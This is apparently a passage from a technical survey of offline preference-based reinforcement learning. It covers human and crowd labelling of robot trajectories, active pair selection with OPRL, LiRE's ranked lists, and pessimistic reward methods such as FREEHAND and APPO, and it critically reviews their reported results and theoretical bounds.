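Kim and colleagues labelled their own data because they expected crowd labels to be noisy and thought that judging robot control required experience. The number of pairs and the time they took varied between datasets:

| Datasets | Pairs labelled per dataset | Reported labelling time |
|---|---:|---|
| AntMaze, medium mazes | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| AntMaze, large mazes | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours |
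| Locomotion, medium-replay | 500 | up to 10 minutes |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 100 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Robot arm, one skilled operator | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| Robot arm, six operators of mixed skill | 500 | up to 10 minutes |

Some of these times are hard to believe. Labelling 500 pairs in 10 minutes leaves 1.2 seconds per pair, but each clip lasts three seconds, so the labeller can't have watched every clip to the end at normal speed. The 100 medium-expert pairs supposedly took at least 36 seconds each, though comparing two good gaits may well be slow. The large-maze figure of four to seven seconds per pair is a more plausible guide to how long human labelling takes.

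The labellers followed written rules. In AntMaze, the first priority was for the four-legged robot to reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling. Labellers ranked a robot lower if it had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal. For the hopper, an unsteady landing counted against a clip even if the robot had travelled further. Labellers could also choose a neutral option.

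These rules describe good behaviour more fully than the benchmark's reward does, but Kim and colleagues still score the policies on that reward. If a hopper learns from the labels to give up some speed for a more careful landing, its score drops even though it is doing what the labellers asked.

### Labels from paid workers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of crowd labels in this field in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. The resulting datasets contain about 15 million steps across 30 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and driving.

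Each worker received a description of the task, the criteria for judging it and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also included pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels from workers whose accuracy on those pairs was too low. During labelling, they checked samples and clarified instructions that workers had misunderstood.

To test the procedure, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 segments from a driving task in which a car turns left across a junction. They then compared three groups of workers. The first saw only the task description, the second also saw the examples, and the third saw both and had its labels filtered. Accuracy rose with each addition, and agreement with the experts reached 98% in the third group. Part of the rise comes from selection, because the filter keeps the workers who agree with the experts.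 The result also covers only one task and doesn't measure how often people agree without coaching.

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on crowd labels, scripted labels and the true reward, running each setting three times. The table gives the policies' average normalised scores with implicit Q-learning. Adroit is a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

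| Reward used for training | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | 81.6 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Scripted labels, MR | 73.7 | 58.9 | 53.5 |
| Crowd labels, MR | 73.3 | 55.9 | 49.3 |
| Scripted labels, transformer | 69.9 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Crowd labels, transformer | 69.1 | 56.1 | 54.1 |

This algorithm performs about the same whether a program or a crowd supplied the labels. But Shin and colleagues found that on many of the locomotion datasets, a policy trained with a constant reward can do about as well as one trained with the true reward, so equal scores on those datasets don't show that the network learned the same thing from both sets of labels.

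The choice of offline algorithm matters more. With TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an online algorithm, MR averaged 74.8 on locomotion with scripted labels and only 51.9 with crowd labels. The transformer did better with crowd labels, averaging 71.8 compared with 63.3 for scripted labels. Some scores vary widely between runs. On one walker2d dataset, MR with crowd labels scored 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. With results this unstable, three runs are too few to say which source of labels is better.

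On the Adroit tasks, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard pessimistic algorithm, scored far higher with learned rewards than with the true reward. It averaged between 40 and 42 with every kind of learned reward and 2.1 with the true reward. Nearly all of the gap came from the three expert datasets, where CQL scored around zero with the true reward and over 100 with rewards learned from scripted labels. A program computed those labels from the true reward, so they can't contain more information about the task than the true reward does. CQL probably failed because of the scale or sparseness of the true reward, and the learned rewards, which a tanh function keeps between −1 and 1, avoided the problem.

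In each of five Atari games, with 2,000 labelled pairs per game, agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than agents trained on scripted labels. In three of the games, the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was clearest in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted labels, but 79.9 with the true reward.

The driving results are different because Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward for training but scored performance by the share of trips that succeeded. The reward has eight parts, including progress along the road, 20 points for arriving, a 40-point penalty for collisions and a small penalty for each lane change. Crowd labels led to a success rate of 70% on the left turn, against 53% for the hand-written reward and 52% for scripted labels. On the other two driving tasks, the hand-written reward did better, by 9 and 5 percentage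 points. Human labels can thus do better than a reward function that describes the goal imperfectly. Most D4RL tasks can't be used to show this, because the reward function is also the score.

### Agreement between people and scripts

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of a scripted teacher on the same pairs and found high rates of disagreement on all tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the labels differed because only the human judge considered which way the robots were heading. In another, the script picked the robot closer to the goal, although that robot had flipped onto its back. For walker2d, the script did not account for a fall.

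The AntMaze examples also show that scripted labels can depend on a reward other than the one used for scoring. The standard AntMaze reward is zero until the robot reaches the goal, so summing it would make almost every pair a tie. A script that ranks the closer robot higher must use some measure of distance.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple collected crowd labels for three simulated tasks, in which a figure has to stand, walk or run. They found that synthetic labels were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances, and that the two kinds of label could lead to similarly good policies without agreeing closely. This could happen if most disagreements are over segments of nearly equal quality, because choosing either one does little harm. So low agreement doesn't by itself make results from synthetic labels misleading, but policies with similar final scores may still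 come from labels that reflect different preferences.

The effect of switching to human labels also varies within a single study. When Kim and colleagues trained MR on the two medium AntMaze datasets, switching from scripted to human labels lowered the score from 64.8 to 31.1 on one and raised it from 4.3 to 19.4 on the other. A researcher could not have predicted either change from the scripted-label scores alone.

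An experiment that uses only scripted labels can show whether a method recovers a known reward from consistent comparisons. This is a useful minimum test, since a method that fails with perfect labels is unlikely to succeed with worse ones. But the scripted labels fit the reward model's assumptions, and the reward used to produce them is also used to evaluate the policy, so small differences between methods are weak evidence about which one would work better with labels from people.

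### Choosing pairs where the networks disagree

The simplest way to choose pairs is to draw segments at random, as Kim and colleagues did. Many random pairs are uninformative, because the network can already predict the label. Shin and colleagues designed OPRL to spend the judge's time on pairs whose labels are harder to predict. It works as follows:

1. Draw a few pairs at random, get labels for them and train an initial reward model. Shin and colleagues started with 5 pairs for mazes and 50 for the half-cheetah.
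2. Draw many candidate pairs from the stored segments and compute a range of plausible predictions for each.
3. Score each candidate by how much its label would be expected to teach the model.
4. Ask the judge about the highest-scoring pair, add the label to the training set and train the model further. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels run out.
5. Relabel the dataset and train a policy as usual.

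A GPU can evaluate many candidates at once, and the search can stop at any time and use the best pair found so far.

OPRL needs several predictions for each pair, but a single network normally gives only one. It can use an ensemble of seven networks with different random starting weights. These networks fit the existing labels in different ways, so they tend to disagree where the labels provide little guidance. Alternatively, it can use *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a single network's last layer, so that 30 passes give 30 slightly different predictions.

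Shin and colleagues tested two ways to score a pair. One, *disagreement*, is p(1−p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict the first segment will be preferred. A four-to-three split among seven networks scores 0.245, a six-to-one split 0.122 and a unanimous vote 0.

*Information gain* also takes into account how confident each network is. If network i gives the first segment a probability pᵢ of winning, and there are M networks, the gain is

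$$I=h\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}p_i\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}h(p_i),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The function h measures uncertainty and is highest at p = 0.5. Suppose half of the networks predict a 95% chance that the first segment is preferred and the other half predict 5%. The average is 50%, which is maximally uncertain, but each network's own prediction is confident. The gain is 0.49, because the label will contradict confident predictions from half of the networks. If the networks instead predict 51% and 49%, the vote is still evenly split and the disagreement score is still at its maximum, but the gain is only 0.0002. Every network's prediction is close to 50%, so the label will provide very little information.

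To test the selection methods, Shin and colleagues chose five D4RL datasets on which training with uninformative rewards did clearly worse than training with the true reward. Flow-merge is a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway. The scores are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
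|---|---:|---:|---:|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

In Shin and colleagues' results, random selection beat ensemble disagreement by 21 points on flow-merge, which contradicts the claim in their discussion that ensemble disagreement outperformed random selection on all five tasks. Dropout did worse than the ensemble, beating random selection in only one of ten comparisons.

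Two of the four wins are also small in terms of actual return. On halfcheetah-random, even training on the true reward produces a robot that barely moves, with a return of 11. The scores of 113.7 and 96.1 correspond to returns of about 52 and −1, while the same algorithm reaches about 4,100 on recordings of a half-trained robot. On the kitchen task, the true reward yields a return of 0.3, so the 25-point lead is a difference of less than 0.1. The maze results are more convincing, but they come from three runs without reported error bars and may owe a lot to chance.

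Results with a different offline algorithm add to the doubt. The table above comes from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. When Shin and colleagues used CQL instead, disagreement scored lower than random selection on both mazes (54.8 versus 87.0 and 33.1 versus 41.1). OPRL chooses its pairs before any policy training begins, so the offline algorithm can't have affected the selection. Either small differences between the learned rewards affect the two algorithms very differently, or the scores are too noisy to rank the selection methods.

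The most consistent evidence for disagreement comes from Shin and colleagues' test of how often the learned rewards predicted the preferred segment in pairs not used for training. After ten rounds of questions, selecting pairs by disagreement gave higher accuracy than random selection in all six environments. Accuracy was 78.3% against 68.6% on maze2d-medium, and 88.1% against 84.1% on flow-merge. But flow-merge is the task on which the disagreement policy did worse, so a reward that predicts labels better doesn't always produce a better policy.

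Yuan and colleagues also tested selection by disagreement with 100 crowd labels, collecting 20 at random and the rest in two rounds of 40. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the score rose from 42.8 with random pairs to 63.3. Only the hopper comparison is safe to use, because two of the three scores they give for an AntMaze dataset match results from other experiments in the paper to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations.

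### The six-person study

Shin and colleagues also tried OPRL with six volunteers. The volunteers taught a simulated ball to reach a goal in the medium maze and to circle anticlockwise in an open one. Retraining the ensemble after every answer would have kept them waiting, so each volunteer labelled 100 random pairs in advance. OPRL chose 15 of the 100 labels for training, and the researchers compared the result with that of training on 15 labels picked at random.

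In the medium maze, selecting pairs by disagreement averaged 117.3 across the volunteers and random selection averaged 119.8, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Random selection did better for four of the six people, and the two methods were practically tied for a fifth. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and drew 15 of them, disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5. Shin and colleagues suggest that a pool of 100 pairs is too small for careful selection to make much difference. That is plausible, but the study provides no evidence that active selection helps when people provide the labels.

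It does show that the rest of the pipeline can work with very few human labels. A policy trained with zero reward scored only 34.5 in this maze, so the ball learned something from a volunteer's 15 comparisons that it didn't learn from the recordings alone. All six volunteers also successfully taught the circling behaviour.

### Ranked lists

Choi and colleagues get more out of each label by reusing segments. In the usual method, 500 questions involve 1,000 different segments, and each segment is compared with only one other. If the network learns that A is preferred to B and C to D, it has no direct evidence about how A compares with C. Their method, LiRE, places segments in a ranked list, so each new answer also implies preferences between pairs the judge never saw.

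The list consists of groups of equally good segments, ordered from worst to best. LiRE inserts a new segment by *binary search*. If the list has seven groups, the judge first compares the new segment with one from the fourth group, then with one from the sixth if the new segment is better or the second if it is worse. A third comparison settles its place. If the judge declares a tie at any point, the segment joins that group and the search ends.

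Each question halves the part of the list where a new segment could go, so ranking M segments takes about M log₂ M questions. The finished list implies a label for all M(M−1)/2 pairs. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 questions. Such a list contained 47 segments in about nine groups on average. Five lists produced about 5,700 labelled pairs from 500 answers, but they covered only about 240 segments, compared with 1,000 for 500 separate pairs.

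The extra pairs also provide information about the size of the differences, even though the judge only labels each pair "better", "worse" or "equal". If C beats B and B beats A, the network has to fit three labels at once, and the comparison between C and A pushes their total predicted rewards further apart. Choi and colleagues call this second-order information.

Longer lists raised success rates. With 500 scripted labels and the linear score function, success at pressing a button from above rose from 36.9% with independent pairs to 53.6% with lists of 10 questions each, 67.2% with lists of 100 and 77.7% with a single list of 500. On a lever-pulling task, lists of 10 made no difference, but a single long list raised success from 70.2% to 99.3%. These comparisons use the same score function and number of questions, so the improvement comes from the lists.

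Using fewer segments can hurt performance on tasks that need variety. On the sweeping task, LiRE reached 77.5%, about the same as independent pairs with the linear function (78.5%). Combining LiRE with OPRL's selection by disagreement helped on two tasks and hurt on a third. Choi and colleagues suspect that selecting by disagreement can yield many similar segments that are hard to tell apart.

### When the ranking is wrong

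The implied labels are correct only if preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A, and if C ties with B and B ties with A, then C ties with A. People may break the first rule when they care about several things at once, such as speed and balance.

A scripted teacher with a tie threshold breaks the second rule even though it makes no errors. If three Meta-World segments have totals of 100, 110 and 120 and the threshold is 12.5, the first two tie and so do the last two, but the third beats the first by 20. If the list contains the 110 segment and LiRE compares the other two with it, all three end up in one group. The network then learns that the 100 and 120 segments are equally good, although a direct comparison would have favored the 120 segment. This may partly explain why a smaller threshold improved LiRE's results.

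A wrong answer at the start of a binary search also creates many false labels, because it sends the segment to the wrong half of the list. A wrong answer at the last step does less harm, because it moves the segment only slightly. A judge that errs 30% of the time answers three questions in a row correctly only 34% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping scripted labels with a probability of up to 0.3. LiRE's success rate fell less steeply than that of MR with the linear function. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of its labels flipped still did better than MR with none flipped. The many implied pairs probably help, since each segment's reward depends on dozens of comparisons and some of the errors cancel. Random flips are a fairly gentle test, though, because errors wouldn't cancel if they came from a person who consistently overlooks the same fault.

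Ranked lists also helped in Choi and colleagues' small test with 200 human labels. They raised the success rate from 38.0% to 78.3% with the exponential score function and from 43.3% to 90.7% with the linear one. The effect is large, but the test covered only one task, and all the labels came from one person who knew the method well.

Ranked lists are also harder to divide among workers, because each question depends on the previous answer. With independent pairs, 100 people can label at the same time. For LiRE, a researcher would have to give each person or small group a separate, shorter list, which loses some of the benefit.

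### Questions aimed at the best policy

OPRL and LiRE are both designed to learn the reward for the recorded segments in general. Some of the labeling this requires is wasted, because finding a good policy only requires knowing which of the good options is best. For example, a person could answer many questions to rank a hopping robot's falls without affecting how the robot eventually hops.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Sim-OPRL. It first uses the recordings to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then simulates promising policies inside this model and asks the judge to compare the simulated trajectories. The method is optimistic about the reward, so it asks about behaviour that might turn out to be best, but it is pessimistic about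 the environment model, so it avoids behaviour that the recordings don't support. No robot has to move, but the judge sees predictions instead of real events. If the model wrongly predicts that a hopper will stay upright, the judge may approve of a movement that would make a real robot fall.

*OPRIDE* compares only recorded segments, but chooses the pairs that should give the most information about the best policy. It also adjusts the discount factor to limit *reward over-optimisation*, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. Such errors are common when there are few labels, and a policy that plans far ahead can be optimised for a large reward that exists only in the network's predictions. With γ = 0.99, an overestimated reward 50 steps away counts for 61% of its predicted value, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for only 0.5%. But a lower discount factor shrinks real rewards just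 as much, so it can make a policy too short-sighted for tasks such as a long maze.

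## Training a policy on the learned reward

The judge gives no further feedback once the reward network is trained. The offline algorithm guards against untested actions but not against wrong rewards, so the effect of a reward error depends on where it occurs and how the algorithm combines rewards from different recordings.

### Relabelling the recordings

Many pipelines relabel the recordings with several reward networks instead of one. Choi and colleagues train three, average their outputs for each step and then apply min-max rescaling. If one network's output for a step is 0.6 too high and the other two are correct, the average is 0.2 too high. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all three share.

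Taking a plain average of several reward networks' outputs gives the most influence to the network with the widest range. Suppose one network gives three steps rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them −0.8, 0.8 and 0. The averages are −0.15, 0.655 and 0.26, which rank the steps exactly as the second network does. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses *ensemble normalisation*, which normalises each network's outputs before averaging them. If we rescale both networks' outputs to run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and the two networks have equal influence.

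Tu and colleagues introduced ensemble normalisation because their reward networks gave almost the same reward to very different steps, which left the offline algorithm with a weak signal. Normalising the averaged reward enlarged the differences between rewards, but it also enlarged the overestimates. Ensemble normalisation kept the differences with smaller errors, and removing it lowered their method's average locomotion score from 82.9 to 80.3.

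With the true reward, however, the same normalisation made their method clearly worse. By contrast, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that removing reward normalisation lowered implicit Q-learning's total return by 17.2%.

Relabelling leaves the record of where episodes ended untouched. Each transition usually carries a flag d, which is 1 if the episode ended there because of a terminal state, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. The training target for the Q-function is

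$$\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

The flag sets all value after a fall to zero, which is why the reward's undetermined zero point matters so much here. When an episode ends at the 1,000-step time limit, the hopper hasn't failed, so the flag should stay at 0. Otherwise the algorithm learns that good hopping sometimes has no future value.

These flags can reveal something about the task that the judge never expressed. In an experiment with a pole mounted on a cart, Shin and colleagues avoided this by recording 1,000 random trajectories that all lasted 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track. Different preferences produced different policies from the same recordings. One policy balanced the pole for an average of 111 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings, and another spun it anticlockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72.

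### Three offline algorithms

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), the advantage A(s,a) of a recorded action is the return that followed it in the recordings minus the estimated value of the state. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[e^{\,bA(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where b controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. With b = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average action. If every reward is zero, all the weights equal 1 and AWR becomes ordinary cloning.

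An error in the learned reward changes AWR's weights exponentially. When b = 1, overrating an action's return by 2 multiplies its weight by 7.4. But the error's effect is limited because, as *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains, AWR estimates the returns of the policy that made the recordings, not what would happen if a better policy took over after the action.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), the usual choice in preference research, does estimate better continuations, but only from recorded actions. It trains the Q-function towards r̂(s,a) + γV(s′). It fits V with the loss given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021):

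$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared error has weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. The resulting V is called an *expectile*. Suppose two actions are equally common in a state and have Q-values of 0 and 1. V is then their average, 0.5, when τ = 0.5, and rises to 0.7 when τ = 0.7. V approaches the maximum Q-value as τ approaches 1 (*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025).

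IQL then trains the policy with AWR's weighted loss, using Q − V as the advantage. Choi and colleagues set τ to 0.7 and b to 3. With these values, the two actions in the example have weights of 2.46 and 0.12, so the policy picks the better one 95% of the time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), IQL's main lesson is that a policy can improve on the data without maximising over unsupported actions.

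V(s′) reflects the better recorded actions at s′, so IQL can estimate the value of a route that combines parts of different recordings. This is called *stitching*. Reward errors spread in the same way. If the learned reward for a step is too high, it raises the value of the state before that step, then the Q-values of all recorded actions that lead to that state, and so on backwards through every connected recording.

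*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual loss for the Q-function. For a single agent, the version in *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) becomes

$$\mathcal L_Q=\mathcal L_{\text{TD}}+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

L_TD is the usual squared error between Q and its training target, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ν is a broad distribution over actions, such as the uniform distribution. Minimising the penalty lowers the Q-values of actions in general and raises those of recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this penalty to obtain a lower bound on the true value.

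After relabelling, CQL's lower bound applies to the value under the learned reward, which may be much higher than the value under the true reward. If the reward network overrates a recorded action, CQL's penalty raises that action's Q-value because the action appears in the dataset. AWR and IQL don't correct the error either. All three algorithms discourage actions that are rare in the dataset, but none adjusts for rewards learned from few comparisons.

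### Too few comparisons and too little coverage

A policy can turn out badly because there are too few comparisons to determine the reward, or because the recordings don't show what a policy's actions would lead to. Let π* be the best policy, π̂ the trained one, J the return under the true reward and Ĵ the return under the learned reward. The shortfall of the trained policy is then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

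The middle bracket is large if the algorithm fails to find a good policy for the learned reward, and poor coverage makes this failure more likely. The first and last brackets come from errors in the learned reward. The last is especially likely to be large, because training selects π̂ for its high learned reward and so favours policies whose reward the network overestimates.

Training with the true reward on the same recordings shows how much of a shortfall comes from the learned reward. On the task of pressing a button from above, the success rate was 88.3% with the true reward but 9.6% with MR and 500 labels, so coverage can't explain the failure. A shortage of labels doesn't explain all of it either, because the success rate was 9.3% when Choi and colleagues doubled the labels to 1,000. When they kept 500 labels but trained the reward networks for 5,000 passes instead of 300, it rose to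 32.9%, so the shorter training had left much of the information in the labels unused.

Reward errors do the most harm for behavior that is well represented in the dataset but rare in the comparisons. Suppose 0.1% of the segments in a million-step hopper dataset show the robot in a deep crouch. Those roughly 1,000 transitions may be enough to learn how to enter and hold the posture. But 500 random pairs contain only 1,000 segments, and there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a crouch. The reward network must then extrapolate from other postures. Suppose the true reward per step is 0.7 for hopping and 0.1 for crouching, and the network predicts hopping correctly but assigns 0.9 to crouching. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 70 under both rewards, while crouching forever is worth 10 under the true reward and 90 under the learned one.

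If each recorded crouch lasts 25 steps, AWR overvalues entering one by a limited amount. The crouch appears better than hopping by 0.2 per step, or about 4.4 in total after discounting. IQL can connect the end of one recorded crouch to the middle of another, so its estimate of the crouch's value can climb towards 90. Pessimism about untested actions does not help, because the recordings include crouches, and the policy would have been safer if they had contained none.

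### Why the best-fitting reward can fail

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the *maximum-likelihood* reward, the one under which the observed labels are most probable. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, studies this method when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the best policy for the maximum-likelihood reward can fail in cases where a policy optimised for a pessimistic estimate of the reward is close to optimal.

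A judge compares two options, A and B, with the same reference. A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, and B wins its only comparison. The maximum-likelihood estimate puts A's reward about 1 above the reference. B's estimate is as high as the model allows, because raising it always makes the single win more probable. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward therefore picks B. But B may be worse than the reference, since even an option whose reward is 1 below the reference wins 27% of its comparisons.

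A pessimistic method uses the lowest reward that is plausible given the labels. If we count a reward as plausible when its log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum, A's reward is at least 0.56 above the reference, while B's could be 1.85 below it, so the method picks A. Both methods use the same labels, but the pessimistic one accounts for how little evidence there is for B.

In the linear setting, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε is proportional to C²d/ε², where d is the number of features and C measures coverage. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. C is large if the target policy differs from the reference in ways that the compared trajectories rarely differ from each other, such as in how deeply the hopper crouches.

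### FREEHAND

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general classes of reward function, including neural networks. They assume that a judge compares whole trajectories. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ and then keeps every reward function in the class 𝒢 that explains the N labels almost as well:

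$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_r(y_n)\ \ge\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_{\hat r}(y_n)-\zeta\Big\}$$

The number ζ sets how much worse the fit may be. From all possible policies, FREEHAND picks the one with the best worst case:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\sigma)]\Big)$$

If no comparison involves a crouch, 𝒢 may contain some functions that give crouching a reward of 0.9 and others that give it 0.1, even though they all fit the labels equally well. The worst case for a crouching policy uses the low value. Hopping appears in many comparisons, so its advantage over other recorded behaviour can't vary much across the functions in 𝒢.

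The subtracted term is the average reward of a reference set of trajectories, for which Zhan and colleagues recommend the recordings themselves. It is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. Suppose two reward functions are plausible and give these average returns:

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Function 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Function 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

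Without the subtraction, the worst cases are 2 for X and 2.5 for Y, so we choose Y. Adding 10 to every value under Function 2 doesn't change how well it fits the labels, but the worst cases become 9 and 6, so we choose X. If we subtract the recordings' average, the worst cases are 1.5 for X and 1 for Y, whatever constant we add. Using the recordings as the reference also guarantees that, with high probability, the policy will do at least as well as their average.

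If the environment's transitions are known and the true reward is in 𝒢, then with probability 1 − δ the policy falls short of a target policy by at most

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where 𝒩 measures how varied the functions in 𝒢 are and c is a fixed constant. The coverage term C is large if a function can predict the differences between compared trajectories well and still be badly wrong about the target policy. The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

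The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is 150 if two trajectories' total rewards can differ by up to 5, and about 72 billion if they can differ by up to 25. This increase reflects a real difficulty, since a judge almost certain to prefer one trajectory reveals little about how much better it is. But the number of labels the bound requires grows with κ², so the bound is far too loose to predict how many a real experiment needs.

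Zhan and colleagues also prove that the usual coverage condition of offline reinforcement learning isn't enough in their setting. Suppose the best action appears in the recordings half the time at each of ten steps, independently across steps. The ratio between the best policy's frequency and the recordings' frequency is then 2 at each step but 1,024 for the complete trajectory. In general, the guarantee needs the ratio for complete trajectories to be bounded.

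Good per-step coverage doesn't guarantee that preference comparisons are enough to evaluate a policy. Suppose every recording takes either action a and then b, or b and then a. Each action occurs half the time at each step, so the policy "a, then a" has good per-step coverage. But comparisons can only show which of the two recorded orders is better, not whether a is a good choice at both steps.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that FREEHAND's planning step is computationally hard in general. Each candidate policy has its own worst-case reward function, and finding it requires searching all the functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. If the transitions are unknown, the algorithm must also search over plausible models of the environment, and the bound gains a second term for how well the data cover the transitions. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit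 on the fit with a penalty, which is easier to optimise.

### APPO

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the search into a game between a policy and a reward model. In their algorithm, APPO, the policy maximises its lead over the recordings, while the model minimises that lead and pays a penalty for moving away from the fitted reward r̂. For a policy π, the model solves

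$$\min_r\ \Big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma^0,\sigma^1\sim\mu}\big|\{r(\sigma^0)-r(\sigma^1)\}-\{\hat r(\sigma^0)-\hat r(\sigma^1)\}\big|\Big)$$

where μ is the policy that made the recordings. The penalty uses pairs of trajectories without labels, so it can draw on the whole dataset.

Lowering the reward of rare behaviour therefore incurs only a small penalty. In the crouch example, if we treat each segment as a complete trajectory, lowering the total reward of every crouch by 20 affects about 0.2% of random pairs, so the penalty is about 0.04λ. The return of a policy that always crouches drops by 20, which outweighs the penalty if λ is below 500. Lowering the reward for hopping would also lower the recordings' return, so a hopping policy's lead over them would barely change.

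Measuring J_r(π) would normally require running the policy. Kang and Oh avoid this by letting the model choose a value function f instead of a reward. The Bellman equation, which links Q-values to rewards, then gives the reward that f implies: f(s,a) minus the expected value of f at the next state under π. After each round, the policy shifts towards actions with high f:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_t(s,a)}$$

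where η is the step size. The theoretical version returns the average of the policies from all rounds.

Kang and Oh's guarantee assumes that the classes of functions they search contain the true reward, the true transitions and all the value functions involved. No trajectory may be more than C_TR times as common under the best policy as in the recordings, and λ must be somewhat larger than C_TR. With high probability, the shortfall is then at most of order

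$$C_{TR}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}\;+\;BH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\ \log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{N}}\;+\;BH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}$$

Here M is the number of labelled pairs, N is now the number of unlabelled pairs, T is the number of rounds, H is the length of an episode and B is the largest possible return. The sizes of the reward, value, transition and action sets appear inside the logarithms. APPO needs about as many labels as FREEHAND but more unlabelled trajectories. Halving the error takes 16 times as many of these trajectories, compared with four times for FREEHAND. This is a reasonable trade if trajectories are much easier to collect than labels.

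The version of APPO that Kang and Oh tested departs from the theory by using 25-step segments instead of whole trajectories and the next recorded state instead of a transition model. They ran it on Choi and colleagues' Meta-World data with 500 scripted labels. Averaged over eight tasks, APPO succeeded 53.9% of the time, against 49.2% for MR with IQL. The gains come from two button tasks, where success rose from 10.1% to 53.5% and from 0.3% to 64.3%. On the other six tasks, MR averaged 63.9% and APPO 52.3%. The largest drop was on sweeping, from 87.0% to 26.8%.

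APPO replaces IQL entirely, so these results don't isolate the effect of pessimism about the reward. Choi and colleagues' ranked lists did much better on the same data, averaging 74.8% with the same number of labels and ordinary IQL. This suggests that extracting more information from the labels helped more here than guarding against errors in the learned reward.

### What judging whole trajectories costs

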